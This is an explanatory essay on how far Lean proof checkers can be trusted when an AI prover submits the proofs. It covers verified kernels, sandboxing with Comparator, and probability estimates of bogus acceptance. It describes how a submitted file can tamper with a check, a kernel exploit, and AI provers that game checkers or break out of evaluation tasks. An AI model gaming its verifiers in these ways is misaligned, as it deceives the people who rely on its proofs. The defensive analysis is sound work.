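Lean Kernel Arena compares checkers by their test results and speed, and its table doesn't record which have soundness proofs. Nine of the 36 checkers listed in November 2026 wrongly accepted at least one test. This is good evidence that they are not fully verified, because a correct proof covering the whole program would have ruled out such an error. The results can't show whether any of the other 27 are fully verified.

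Seven of the checkers are written in Lean, which makes it possible to prove things about their code directly. Three of the seven, canonical-min and the two metalean checkers, accepted invalid tests, so writing a checker in a language that supports proofs evidently isn't enough to guarantee soundness.

Another of the seven, con-leche, accepted no invalid tests and declined nine tests. One of the site's valid tests, also called con-leche, is a 669 MB file, larger than the one for Lean's standard library. If the file comes from the checker's own code, as the name suggests, the project may contain a lot of proofs. But the file's size doesn't show what those proofs establish. A soundness theorem would have to cover inductive types and the addition of new theorems to go further than Lean4Lean's.

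Descriptions of checkers can also claim too much. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes a kernel that an AI agent wrote entirely in Vow, a new programming language for AI agents. The description calls the kernel "sound-by-construction on what it accepts" because it declines input that uses unsupported features. But the kernel accepted two invalid tests. Declining such input is sensible, but it doesn't prevent errors in how the kernel checks everything else.

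### What users still have to trust

Even a complete proof depends on a definition of what the checker should do. If a developer forgets the condition on substitution in both the formal definition of the logic and the checker, the checker will follow the definition, but both will be wrong. Trying to prove the logic sound would expose the mistake, because no model could satisfy the faulty rule. If a verification project only shows that the algorithm follows the logic, people still have to examine the definition themselves.

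The checker also has to read its input correctly. In a discussion of Lean Kernel Arena, Snir Broshi pointed out that the parser, the code that turns a file into formulas, could change the meaning of a theorem. cake_lpr's theorem covers parsing, but Lean4Lean's proof begins after Lean has loaded the expressions into memory.

A proof about source code doesn't cover the compiler either. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why reading the compiler's source code isn't enough:

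1. An attacker changes a compiler so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. The attacker also makes the compiler recognise its own source code. Whenever it compiles a new version of itself, it adds both changes to the result.
3. The attacker compiles this compiler and then removes the changes from the source code. The source now looks innocent, but every compiler that people build from it with the altered one contains both changes.

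The same trick could make a proof checker accept any proof that contains a secret phrase. When Carneiro announced lean4lean, another user jokingly suggested trying the trick in Lean. The idea is worth taking seriously because Lean's developers are writing more and more of Lean in Lean, so they need an existing version to build a new one.

CakeML's developers reduced this risk by having their compiler compile itself inside HOL4's logic instead of using an ordinary compiler. They also proved that the resulting machine code is correct. HOL4 itself still runs on software that ordinary compilers produced, but an attacker would have to make that software recognise and corrupt a HOL4 proof. As another defence, David A. Wheeler proposed rebuilding a suspect compiler from its source using an unrelated compiler and comparing the results. If the results are identical, the suspect compiler contains nothing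 that isn't in its source, unless both compilers contain the same hidden attack.

An AI that only submits proofs can't alter the compiler. That protection is lost if the same AI also contributes code to the compiler or its libraries, as AI systems now do for much ordinary software.

Accidental faults in the supporting software are more likely. In 2026, a programmer tested a program verified in Lean and found two bugs, neither of them in the verified code. One let an attacker make the program unusable, because nobody had specified how it should behave in that situation. The other was a heap overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. In a heap overflow, a program writes past the end of its reserved memory and can overwrite other data.

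This bug was in Lean's runtime, not its kernel, and it didn't let anyone prove a false theorem by ordinary means. But a checker written in Lean also depends on the runtime. If a specially made proof file triggered an overflow while being read, it might change the checker's data or even its verdict, although every theorem about the checker's source code would still be true. Candle and cake_lpr are better protected, because their proofs cover the machine code and its use of memory.

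The proofs that reach machine code still assume that the processor works as its formal model describes and that the operating system loads the program and its input unchanged. These assumptions are usually reasonable, but the proofs cannot test them.

### Proving a checker correct in its own system

Verifying Lean's checker in Lean might seem circular, because a soundness bug in Lean's kernel could let it accept a false proof that lean4lean is correct. The risk is small when an honest person writes the proof, because the proof would have to use the bug by accident. Attempting the proof can also expose a bug in the kernel that checks it, as Carneiro's attempt did.

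The risk is larger if an AI writes the correctness proof and gains from its acceptance. A bug in the current kernel could then help a flawed checker replace it. People can reduce this risk by checking the proof with several unrelated checkers, or by writing it in a different system, as Candle's developers did with HOL4. They only have to do this once for each version of the checker, so the check can be much slower and more careful than for ordinary theorems.

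### Verified checkers as everyday tools

Speed is no longer a strong argument against verified checkers. In Carneiro's paper, lean4lean took 58.8 minutes to check Mathlib and the libraries it depends on, compared with 44.5 minutes for the official C++ kernel. Lean Kernel Arena later measured a gap of only 20%. con-leche is about twice as fast as the official kernel on the same library, so a checker written in Lean doesn't have to be slow.

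lean4lean was much slower at first. In October 2023, a user stopped it after it had run on Mathlib for nine hours. Carneiro found that the official C++ kernel checked one lemma in 9.4 seconds, while lean4lean took at least five minutes. Fixing a few performance bugs brought most files to within a factor of two of the C++ kernel. Each optimisation makes the checker harder to verify because it needs its own proof, but a checker without optimisations may be too slow on certain theorems to be useful.

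Missing features are a more serious obstacle. MetaRocq's checker can't yet check Rocq's standard library because it doesn't support template polymorphism or eta-conversion, a rule that treats a function f as equal to the function that takes x and returns f(x). Candle works for people who already use HOL Light, but someone with a Lean proof must first translate it into a different logic.

Keeping a verified checker up to date may be the largest burden. lean4lean checks that Lean's basic definitions match the ones it was written for, so a change to those definitions can make it reject files from a new version of Lean. This happened in February 2026, when Breitner updated some of the tests on the Lean Kernel Arena. Adjusting a program to a new version might take a day, but repairing its correctness proof can take much longer if the rules of the logic have changed. Candle could have a complete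 proof partly because higher-order logic has changed very little in decades, whereas Lean's developers still change its kernel often.

Developers could avoid the delay by freezing the logic, but then users would have to do without new features. Carneiro would prefer to use the verification to justify each change to the kernel before users receive it. For example, a developer who wanted to add a faster way of handling nested types would have to prove that the change doesn't make the kernel accept anything it used to reject. This would have been unrealistic for most software a few years ago, but AI provers may make it practical because they are increasingly able to write long, tedious formal proofs of this kind.

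No Lean checker has a complete correctness proof yet, so lean4lean alone can't replace running several independent checkers. Its partial proof doesn't justify trusting it more than nanoda on files that define unusual types. SAT certificates use a simple, stable logic, so there is little reason to check them with an unverified checker unless the verified one is too slow.

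## Running the check where the prover cannot interfere

Even a kernel with a complete correctness proof can give a wrong result if other code changes its memory while it runs. This can happen in Lean because a proof normally arrives as a Lean file, and building that file runs the proof author's code, which shares memory with the kernel. An AI that benefits when its proof is accepted can therefore tamper with the check instead of looking for a flaw in the kernel's rules.

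### Why a submitted proof is also a program

A Lean file can contain custom tactics and commands that Lean runs as it reads the file. These are ordinary programs, so they can do things unrelated to proofs, such as deleting the user's documents or connecting to the internet. Opening the file in an editor is enough to start them, because the editor runs the tactics to display the state of the proof. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) compares the danger to the ILOVEYOU virus, which spread through email attachments in 2000.

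In the same discussion, Niels Voss described an extreme case in which a Lean file installs a virus that changes Lean so that it always accepts certain proofs. The file's author could present the change as a repair to the user's installation. No later check on that computer could be trusted, including checks of honest people's proofs.

Tampering can also be much simpler. A program in the file can:

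- add a theorem to Lean's table without sending it to the kernel;
- turn on a debugging option that makes Lean skip the kernel;
- give the kernel data that ordinary Lean code could never produce;
- change what the axiom report displays.

All four tricks could work even if the kernel's rules were perfect.

### The checks in Lean's manual

The Lean Language Reference, which classes "un-reviewed AI-generated proofs and programs" as malicious, describes four checks, in order of strictness.

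The weakest check is the pair of blue marks in the editor, which catch a gap in the theorem's own proof or an accidental bug in a tactic. The user still has to trust the file itself and every library it imports.

The axiom report also covers the lemmas behind the theorem, but the command that produces it runs in a session that the submitted file can influence. Rute noted that Lean users disagreed about whether the command belonged to the trusted base or was only a convenience.

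lean4checker starts again in a new process. When Lean builds a file, it saves the resulting definitions and proofs in a compiled file. lean4checker reads the compiled file and sends its contents through the official kernel again. If a program has added a theorem to the table without a valid proof, the kernel now gets a chance to reject it. The second pass also catches mistakes in Lean's own bookkeeping, such as errors that arise when it processes several proofs in parallel. The manual recommends running lean4checker automatically as part of a project's routine tests.

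lean4checker doesn't examine what the theorem states, so it accepts Rute's example of a file that redefines + as multiplication and then proves 1 + 0 = 0. lean4checker also trusts that the compiled file is well formed, and it can't help if building the file has already compromised the computer.

The strictest check is Comparator, which builds the proof in isolation and compares the result with a separate, trusted copy of the statement. Someone who works through the checks in order will stop different tricks at different points:

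| Trick | First check that stops it |
|---|---|
| A placeholder in the theorem itself | Editor marks |
| A placeholder or an added axiom in a lemma | Axiom report |
| A theorem added to the table without a valid proof | lean4checker |
| A new meaning for a symbol in the statement | Comparator |
| Malformed data in the compiled file | Comparator |
| An attack on the user's Lean installation | Comparator |

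The manual reserves Comparator for high-risk cases, which in newer editions include unaligned AI. This is hard to reconcile with the manual's classification, which would treat an AI's unreviewed proof of a minor lemma as malicious even though little depends on it. Comparator uses few enough resources that there is little reason to use a weaker check on any AI proof that nobody has read.

The Lean Language Reference now also recommends a second kernel. In an older edition, Comparator used only the official kernel. By the edition for version 4.31.0, the manual advised running Comparator with external checkers enabled. This advice came before the Collatz "disproof", which Comparator accepted when using only the official kernel.

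### How Comparator works

Rute proposed an official tool of this kind in May 2025, soon after the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 episode. He wanted developers to treat any failure of the tool as seriously as a kernel bug. The Lean FRO then developed Comparator, with feedback from the team behind AIMO, a series of AI mathematics competitions. In December, Rute still described such tools as "at best, in beta".

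Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package index, explains the procedure. The user writes a challenge file, which states the theorem and has `sorry` in place of a proof. The AI supplies a solution file with the same theorem and an actual proof. The check then runs as follows:

1. The user lists the theorem's name and the axioms that the proof may use, normally the three standard ones.
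2. Comparator builds the challenge file and exports the result as text.
3. Comparator builds the solution file in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do. Code in the solution can read the computer's files, but it can write only to the project's build folder and to a system folder for devices.
4. A separate program, lean4export, reads the compiled solution and writes its definitions and proofs out as text. It also runs in a sandbox.
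5. Outside the sandbox, Comparator reads the text and builds the expressions afresh.
6. Comparator confirms that the theorem's statement matches the one in the challenge, along with every definition that the statement relies on.
7. Comparator searches the proof and its lemmas for axioms that aren't on the user's list.
8. Comparator sends the solution through the official kernel, and also through nanoda if the user has turned that on.

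Step 6 fails if the AI's file redefines a term in the statement, such as "prime" in a conjecture about prime numbers, because the definition no longer matches. It also fails if the theorem is missing from the compiled file, as it was in DeepSeek's case.

Before Comparator's release, Henrik Böving told Rute (2025, *FRO's new verifier*) that a malicious compiled file might take control of whichever program reads it. If Comparator read the file directly, an attacker could make it print that the proof was accepted. When a separate exporter reads the file instead, the attacker can only change the text sent to Comparator, and that text still has to pass the remaining steps. Comparator's core logic, without the surrounding protections, was only 176 lines.

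Joseph Myers asked whether a solution could tamper with Lean's most basic definitions. Böving said it could in principle, if the statement didn't use the altered definition, though he thought the attack unlikely. Such tampering matters because the official kernel's fast arithmetic doesn't check those definitions, as Carneiro found. Comparator now compares the basic definitions that the kernel treats specially, even if the statement doesn't mention them.

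Reservoir's example configuration leaves nanoda off, so a user who copies it gets a weaker check than the manual recommends. The official kernel also runs inside Comparator's own process. The page's justification is that, at worst, the kernel would wrongly accept a proof, which could also happen in a separate process. That argument is good for a single kernel, but with two, a proof that corrupted the official kernel's memory might also make Comparator ignore nanoda's result. A user can avoid this risk by running nanoda separately on the exported text.

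### A malformed number

Before Comparator, the safest option for many users was SafeVerify, a tool by GasStationManager. According to its Reservoir page, SafeVerify, like Comparator, compares a submission with a target file. It replays both files through the kernel and allows only the three standard axioms. Most of its code comes from lean4checker, and like lean4checker it reads compiled files instead of text.

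*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, January 2026) presented a Lean file that "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem. The file put a malformed value where the kernel expected a natural number, and the kernel's fast arithmetic then evaluated that value as both greater than a certain number and not greater than it. The theorem followed from this contradiction, and the axiom report listed only `propext`. lean4checker and SafeVerify accepted the proof, but Comparator rejected it.

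The difference lies in how the tools read the proof. A compiled Lean file is close to a copy of the computer's memory. It contains pointers, which are numbers that tell a program where to find other data, and Lean follows them without checking that they make sense. A malformed value can therefore survive being saved and loaded. The export format cannot represent such a value, so lean4export wrote down an ordinary number instead. One of the two comparisons was false for that number, so the kernel rejected the proof.

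GasStationManager fixed SafeVerify within six hours. The tool was already supposed to ban the "unsafe" definitions that Hanson's file used, but it looked for them only after the replay, which had left them out. It now looks for them before the replay.

Böving thought the natural number was a distraction, because an attacker could forge other internal data, such as the hash codes that the kernel uses to compare expressions quickly. He described everyday Lean as a fast version that assumes its user is "kind and well intended", and he suspected that Rocq's kernel had the same weakness. In his view, the only consistent defence is never to load a compiled file from somebody untrusted. This is a better defence than SafeVerify's repair, which bans one trick but leaves others available, because exporting to text rules out the whole class of malformed values.

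Later bugs suggest how much this isolation helps. The August release notes in the Lean Language Reference list six fixes for actual or possible soundness problems. Four of these, including the bug Hulin found in July, didn't affect people who used Comparator, but guarding against the other two required a second kernel.

### Whether users face such an attacker

AI companies might worry about a model gaming Lean, but Vlad Tsyrklevich questioned whether most Lean users had any reason to. He was more concerned about the security of his own computer. To read a formal proof properly, people have to run it in an editor, where its code could attack their computers. An attacker who compromised one trusted Mathlib reviewer could reach everyone who runs that reviewer's code.

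Böving replied that Comparator was meant for automated competitions, including ones that use a blockchain. He also wanted an official judge for public claims, since Lean's developers can't correct everyone who posts a simple trick online. Tsyrklevich doubted that blockchain projects would succeed, and he thought that people with delusions about their AI's discoveries wouldn't listen to a judge anyway. The marketplace Hanson had mentioned was indeed using play money, because its creator, Vadim Fomin, wasn't confident it was robust.

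For a mathematician who formalises her own theorem, Tsyrklevich is right, since she has no reason to forge her own compiled files. But training a prover on accepted proofs can unintentionally create the attacker, as the DeepSeek and LongCat cases suggest. Those models used fairly crude tricks inside Lean, but AI agents have also broken out of their assigned tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, an incident that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined for the evaluation organisation METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

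### Using Comparator in competitions and training

Lean's AI formalization leaderboard uses Comparator to judge submissions automatically. Most of the leaderboard's problems are hard but have known solutions. A submission has to be correct and pass Comparator, but it doesn't have to be readable.

The company Axiom offers Comparator as a service and runs it in a container, which adds another layer of isolation. According to its documentation, the service recognises success by a phrase in Comparator's output. That output also includes build messages. If messages from the solution file can appear there, a solution could fake success by printing the phrase. The service also returns Comparator's exit code, which is a safer signal because printing a message doesn't change it.

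Comparator is harder to use during training. Jannis Limperg pointed out that expensive graphics processors sit idle while a developer waits for proof checks. In Böving's test, checking one recent proof took 20 seconds on a single processor core, and he guessed that training would need each check to take about a second or less. However, separate cores can check separate proofs. At 20 seconds each, 1,000 cores would check DeepSeek's 8,192 attempts per iteration in less than three minutes, even if every attempt were good enough to reach Comparator.

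Böving suggested making the check faster by accepting a trusted library's theorems without rechecking their proofs. He didn't want to add this to the official tool, because people would be unsure what an acceptance meant. Voss asked that any fast version have a different name, so that its flaws wouldn't damage trust in the full version. Rute worried that developers without a fast tool would use weaker checks and train their models to exploit them.

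Developers could also run a fast check on every proof and Comparator on a sample. Checking 82 accepted proofs per iteration, equal to 1% of DeepSeek's attempts, would take 27 minutes of processor time. If one accepted proof in a hundred used an exploit that Comparator stops, each iteration's sample would have a 56% chance of including one. Over ten iterations, the chance would be above 99.9%. Developers could then stop training before the exploit became common.

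### What the user still has to trust

Comparator can only compare the solution with the statement it receives, so the user has to trust the challenge file, everything it imports, and the project's configuration. Rute expected many challenge files to contain mistakes. He suggested having a program extract the challenge from a finished AI proof, but Böving warned that this could easily go wrong, because the whole check depends on the challenge being trustworthy.

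Some challenges also leave a definition for the solver to fill in, which makes them easier to game. For example, a challenge might ask the solver to say whether the Riemann hypothesis is true and prove that its answer is equivalent to the hypothesis. The solver can answer "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove the equivalence in one step. Comparator would accept this, so its documentation requires a further check of every such answer, possibly by a person.

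The sandbox also has weaknesses. Comparator uses a Linux tool called landrun, which had a known vulnerability that the developers expected Linux 7.1 to fix. Until then, users have to start Comparator with a longer command that blocks the attack and avoid running it from an account with administrator privileges. Böving was uneasy about letting the solution write to the device folder and invited others to work out a narrower set of permissions.

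The sandbox also gives no protection if the user has already built the AI's file outside it. A user might naturally open a surprising proof in the editor before checking it, and the file could then alter the challenge or the checking tools. Comparator's guarantee therefore applies only if the user runs Comparator before opening or building the file elsewhere.

Users also need genuine copies of the tools. An attacker who could replace someone's copy of Comparator wouldn't need a kernel bug. By default, Comparator finds its helper programs by searching a list of folders for their names, so a fake lean4export in an earlier folder would run instead of the real one. Users can prevent this by giving the full location of each program. Users who follow the instructions also build landrun from its latest source code, which can change at any time, so anyone who publishes a result should record the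 exact version of every tool.

Lean's runtime, which sits beneath the kernel, had another fault besides the heap overflow. OpenAI's Daniel Selsam found it using the company's internal models, and it was one of three soundness problems fixed in September, according to the release notes in the Lean Language Reference. The runtime counts the references to each object so that it can free the object's memory when the count reaches zero. A specially made input could push the count past its 32-bit limit, and on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could use the error to prove False. Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda, weren't affected.

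The same release requires version 6.3.0 or later of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases. In another of the three problems that Selsam reported, the official kernel and nanoda both accepted the false proof, so a user who followed the manual's advice could still have been fooled.

For a very important theorem, Voss recommended using two computers. One builds the AI's file, and the other, which has never run any of the AI's code, checks the result. Comparator supports this because it can start from a solution already built elsewhere. It still exports the compiled files in a sandbox, since they come from a machine the AI may have compromised.

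## How much an accepted proof should raise confidence

The verdict could still be wrong even after someone runs every recommended check on a separate computer. How much to trust it depends on the checker, how likely the statement was to be true to begin with, and how often this prover finds genuine proofs of similar statements.

### From an acceptance to a probability

A rough calculation needs three numbers:

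- p is the chance that the statement is true, judged before anyone has seen a proof.
- s is the chance that the prover finds a genuine proof if the statement is true.
- f is the chance that the prover, when it has no genuine proof, gets a bogus one accepted.

Suppose that the logic is sound, so no false statement has a genuine proof, and that the checker accepts every genuine proof. An acceptance can then come about in three ways:

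1. The statement is true and the prover finds a genuine proof. This has probability p × s.
2. The statement is true, the prover finds no genuine proof, and the checker accepts a bogus one. This has probability p × (1 − s) × f.
3. The statement is false and the checker accepts a bogus proof. This has probability (1 − p) × f.

The statement is true in cases 1 and 2. Dividing their combined probability by the total for all three gives

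P(true | accepted) = p(s + (1 − s)f) / (p(s + (1 − s)f) + (1 − p)f)

Here are some illustrative values for a statement that is as likely to be true as false, so p = 0.5:

| Statement | s | f | P(true given acceptance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine lemma | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Hard open problem | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.92 |
| Hard open problem, with a better checker | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |

The drop from 0.999 to 0.92 is easier to understand as a count. Suppose the prover tries 100,000 statements, half of them true, and f is 0.001:

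| Accepted proofs | Routine lemmas | Hard open problems |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 45,000 | 500 |
| Bogus, but the statement is true | 5 | 50 |
| Bogus, and the statement is false | 50 | 50 |

The checker accepts about 50 false theorems among the lemmas and about 50 among the open problems. These make up one in 900 of the accepted lemmas but one in 12 of the accepted open problems. An accepted proof therefore deserves less confidence where genuine proofs are rarest, which is also where people most want an AI's help.

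An acceptance multiplies the odds that the statement is true by s/f + (1 − s), which is about 900 for the routine lemma and 11 for the open problem. If the prover has no chance of finding a genuine proof, the factor is 1, so an acceptance should not raise confidence.

How much confidence an accepted proof justifies also depends on the starting odds. Someone who gave a disproof of the Collatz conjecture a 1% chance beforehand, and used the open-problem figures with f = 0.001, would reach only 10% after Lean accepted one, so readers of Kumar's "disproof" were right to suspect the checker first.

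### Why nobody knows f

Developers can estimate s by testing a prover on problems whose answers they know. They can't determine f from the checker alone, because f also depends on the prover. The same kernel might have an f near zero with a student and a much larger one with an AI trained for months with rewards for accepted proofs.

A more skilful prover usually has a higher s as well, so more skill can make an acceptance stronger or weaker evidence that the statement is true. Suppose a new model doubles s on hard problems, from 0.01 to 0.02, but is ten times better at finding exploits, so f rises from 0.001 to 0.01. The chance that an accepted statement is true then falls from 92% to 75%.

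One way to measure f is to ask the prover to prove statements known to be false and count how many of the proofs the checker accepts. If it accepts none for 3,000 statements, f is below 0.001 with 95% confidence. Showing that f is below 0.0001 would take about 30,000 statements. The false statements would have to look as hard as the real problems, and a prover that recognised the test could avoid using its exploit. Another test, which takes less work, is to ask the prover to prove both a statement and its negation. If the checker accepts both proofs, it is broken, but this test catches only a prover that uses its exploit indiscriminately.

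The formula also treats each problem separately, but bogus proofs are likely to affect many problems at once, because a single proof of False works on every problem. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a prover has an exploit, which it would use whenever it got stuck. Then f is 0.01 on average, and one accepted open problem has only a 67% probability of being true. A hundred accepted theorems from the same prover would not be independent pieces of evidence.

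However, such a prover could be detected because it would succeed on every statement. Under the open-problem figures, an honest prover would solve about five statements in a thousand, while the cheating prover would have proofs accepted for all thousand. Anyone judging an accepted proof therefore needs to know how often the prover failed.

### Rechecking after a repair

A submitted proof stays fixed while checkers improve, so when developers repair a soundness bug in Lean, users can run their stored proofs through the new kernel. If f was 0.001 and the repaired bug accounted for half of it, confidence in a hard theorem whose proof passes again rises from 92% to about 95%. A failure would show that the proof relied on the bug or that the new kernel is too strict.

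Checking even a very long proof takes little computing time. The official kernel checks navier-stokes-euler, the 1.5 GB test file on the Lean Kernel Arena, in 11.2 minutes, and the fastest checker on the site takes about 16 seconds. Judging by its name, the file comes from the Lean proofs that OpenAI published in September 2026 about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

Whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time, is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a prize of $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal AI system had found such a breakdown. The system took about 88 hours to find the argument, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 to write it in Lean and verify it. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the description of the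 Lean files, gives two theorems, which hold for every positive viscosity:

- In unbounded space, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time.
- In a space that repeats periodically, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution lasts for all time.

The files also cover a result about the Euler equations, which omit viscosity. Of the 36 checkers on the Arena, 27 accept navier-stokes-euler, though several of these share code. Eight decline it or run out of time. Only lean4lean rejects it, probably because of a limitation in that checker.

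Most of the effort in rechecking is organisational. Someone has to keep the stored proof, notice when a fix to the checker is released, and know what relies on the theorem in case the recheck fails. The recheck also has to cover the libraries. According to the Lean Language Reference, lean4checker can save time by assuming that chosen modules are correct, but a kernel bug could have let a false lemma into one of them.

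### Narrower rules for proofs

A user who already refuses proofs that rely on native evaluation could also refuse other features with a bad record. A rule against new nested inductive types, for example, would have stopped the Collatz "disproof" before it reached the kernel.

Such a rule also rules out some genuine proofs, so it lowers s as well as f. It is worth having if f falls by a larger proportion. If a restriction halves s on a hard problem, from 0.01 to 0.005, and cuts f from 0.001 to 0.0001, the user gets half as many theorems, but the chance that an accepted statement is true rises from 92% to 98%.

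The Arena's results give some idea of how restrictions limit what a checker can handle in practice. con-leche declines six of the 150 valid tests, yet it checks all of Mathlib and navier-stokes-euler. Breitner's much smaller checker, mini, declines or fails to finish 45 of the valid tests and can't handle Mathlib at all. So a checker can leave out some features and still handle ordinary mathematics, but not if it supports only a very small fragment of Lean. The results don't show how much of Mathlib could still be checked if nested types were banned, and an author who needs a forbidden feature may have to use a longer and slower construction.

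### Separating the reward from the verdict

If a checker's verdicts don't affect a prover's reward, training doesn't reward the prover for exploiting that checker's flaws. A developer can therefore train the AI against some checkers and keep another for the final decision. Meituan's researchers did something similar with LongCat-Flash-Prover. A stricter check, which had played no part in its training up to that point, revealed that it was cheating.

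The drawback is that the developer can't use the reserved checker to improve the prover. Meituan's model learned to produce more genuine proofs once its reward included the stricter check, so keeping the best check out of training can lower s. It probably makes sense to train with strict checks and reserve one that works differently. Even then, the reserved checker becomes less useful if the developer tries many versions of the prover and always keeps the one that does best on it, because that choice acts as a reward too.

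A user who pays for proofs could also pay the same amount whether or not the checker accepts them. That removes the incentive to cheat, but also much of the incentive to work on finding a valid proof.

### Reading the argument

The readable proofs that Paulson recommends are a useful second safeguard against an AI prover, because human readers and kernels tend to miss different things. If a kernel fails to detect an invalid label deep inside a type, a reader may still wonder why a proof about whole numbers needs such a strange type.

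If readers catch nine out of ten bogus proofs that get past the checker, f falls from 0.001 to 0.0001 and confidence in a hard theorem rises from 92% to 99%, the same as with a checker that has a tenth of the flaws. But experts have to spend weeks or months on a long proof, and they may reject some genuine ones. An AI may also write well enough to persuade a tired referee that a bogus proof is correct.

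Most mathematicians would rather read a paper than a Lean file, but the two may contain different arguments. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factors the formula as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write this argument in Lean. The model instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it.

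They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of the input, whereas the corresponding Lean theorem needs five. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean code prove different bounds by different methods. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, only that the Lean check doesn't establish that it is correct.

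They also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a program ever stops), which no algorithm can solve. A perfect automatic translator is therefore impossible, but people can still compare a particular paper with its Lean version. When they pointed GPT-6 Astra to the lemma about derivatives, it found the mismatch in less than four minutes.

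The mismatch gives little reason to doubt the theorem itself. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. Two separate proofs of one theorem are better evidence than one if people examine both. But a referee who skims the paper because Lean has accepted the theorem adds no independent evidence, and later mathematicians may build on a lemma from the paper that nobody has checked.

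### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation of an internal model on roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

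The warning proved right within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). The error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting statements. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's internal audit with finding the problem, while Infobae's later article, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. A Lean proof would normally expose a sign error, but only if it followed the same argument as the manuscript.

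Mathematicians have mostly treated the Lean proofs as the trustworthy part. Quanta reported in September that the Lean check had given them confidence in the Navier–Stokes result, and nobody seems to have accused the October proofs of exploiting a kernel bug. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable and worries mainly about those without Lean proofs. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty number theory manuscripts. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a Lean proof.

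Reading the proofs has been a weaker safeguard than Paulson would like. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, although Hector Pasten thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. For a result like that, the Lean proof may be the only evidence most people can use.

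The strength of that evidence depends partly on how many attempts failed. If each of the 372 groups has one main result, about 156 have Lean proofs. Suppose the model also tried to get Lean proofs accepted for the rest of the 4,000 problems. With an f of 0.001, about four of the accepted proofs would be bogus, or 2% to 3% of them. With an f of 0.01, about 38 would be, or a quarter. These figures are probably too high, because OpenAI is unlikely to have attempted Lean proofs of problems its model had no written solution for. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, arguing that this is how open science works. Publishing them would also help outsiders improve on these guesses.

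The Lean files are public, so anyone can check them with current versions of Comparator and several kernels, and recheck them after the next repair to these tools. That is a good reason to be more confident in those results than in a bare announcement from OpenAI. Later in October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, but kept the text private. According to Hindustan Times, a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it.

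### When a mistake can't be undone

The committee can safely wait before releasing a proof, and it can withdraw one that turns out to be wrong. OpenAI keeps earlier versions of its manuscripts public, so readers can see what changed. A false theorem wastes people's time and gets used to prove other results before it is withdrawn, but mathematicians can usually trace those results and withdraw them too.

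People would also like to use proofs to authorise actions. In Tegmark and Omohundro's programme, an AI would supply a safety proof with each action it recommends. Suppose a chemical plant installs an AI-written controller because the checker accepted a proof that two valves never open together. If the proof was invalid and the plant explodes, rechecking the proof with a repaired kernel will help investigators but will come too late to prevent the explosion.

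The formula shows how much stronger the evidence has to be. Let B be the benefit of acting if the statement is true, and L the loss from acting if it is false. Acting is worthwhile only if the odds that the statement is true are better than L to B. When L is a thousand times B and p is 0.5, the checking process has to meet these limits:

| Safety proof | s | Largest acceptable f |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.9 | about 1 in 1,100 |
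| Very hard to find | 0.01 | about 1 in 100,000 |

92% confidence may be enough for a mathematician who can correct a mistake next month, but it would be reckless to rely on it for an action that could destroy the plant. The risk also grows with the number of actions. If an AI receives permission for 1,000 actions, each based on a proof that leaves a 0.1% chance that the statement is false, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the statements is false, assuming the errors are independent.

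The operators can delay an irreversible step while other people attack the proof and the checker, or start with a reversible version of the action. Both take time, which the operators may not have in an emergency. They can also insist on a controller simple enough for its safety proof to be routine. That raises s without requiring a better checker, though the simpler design may be less efficient.
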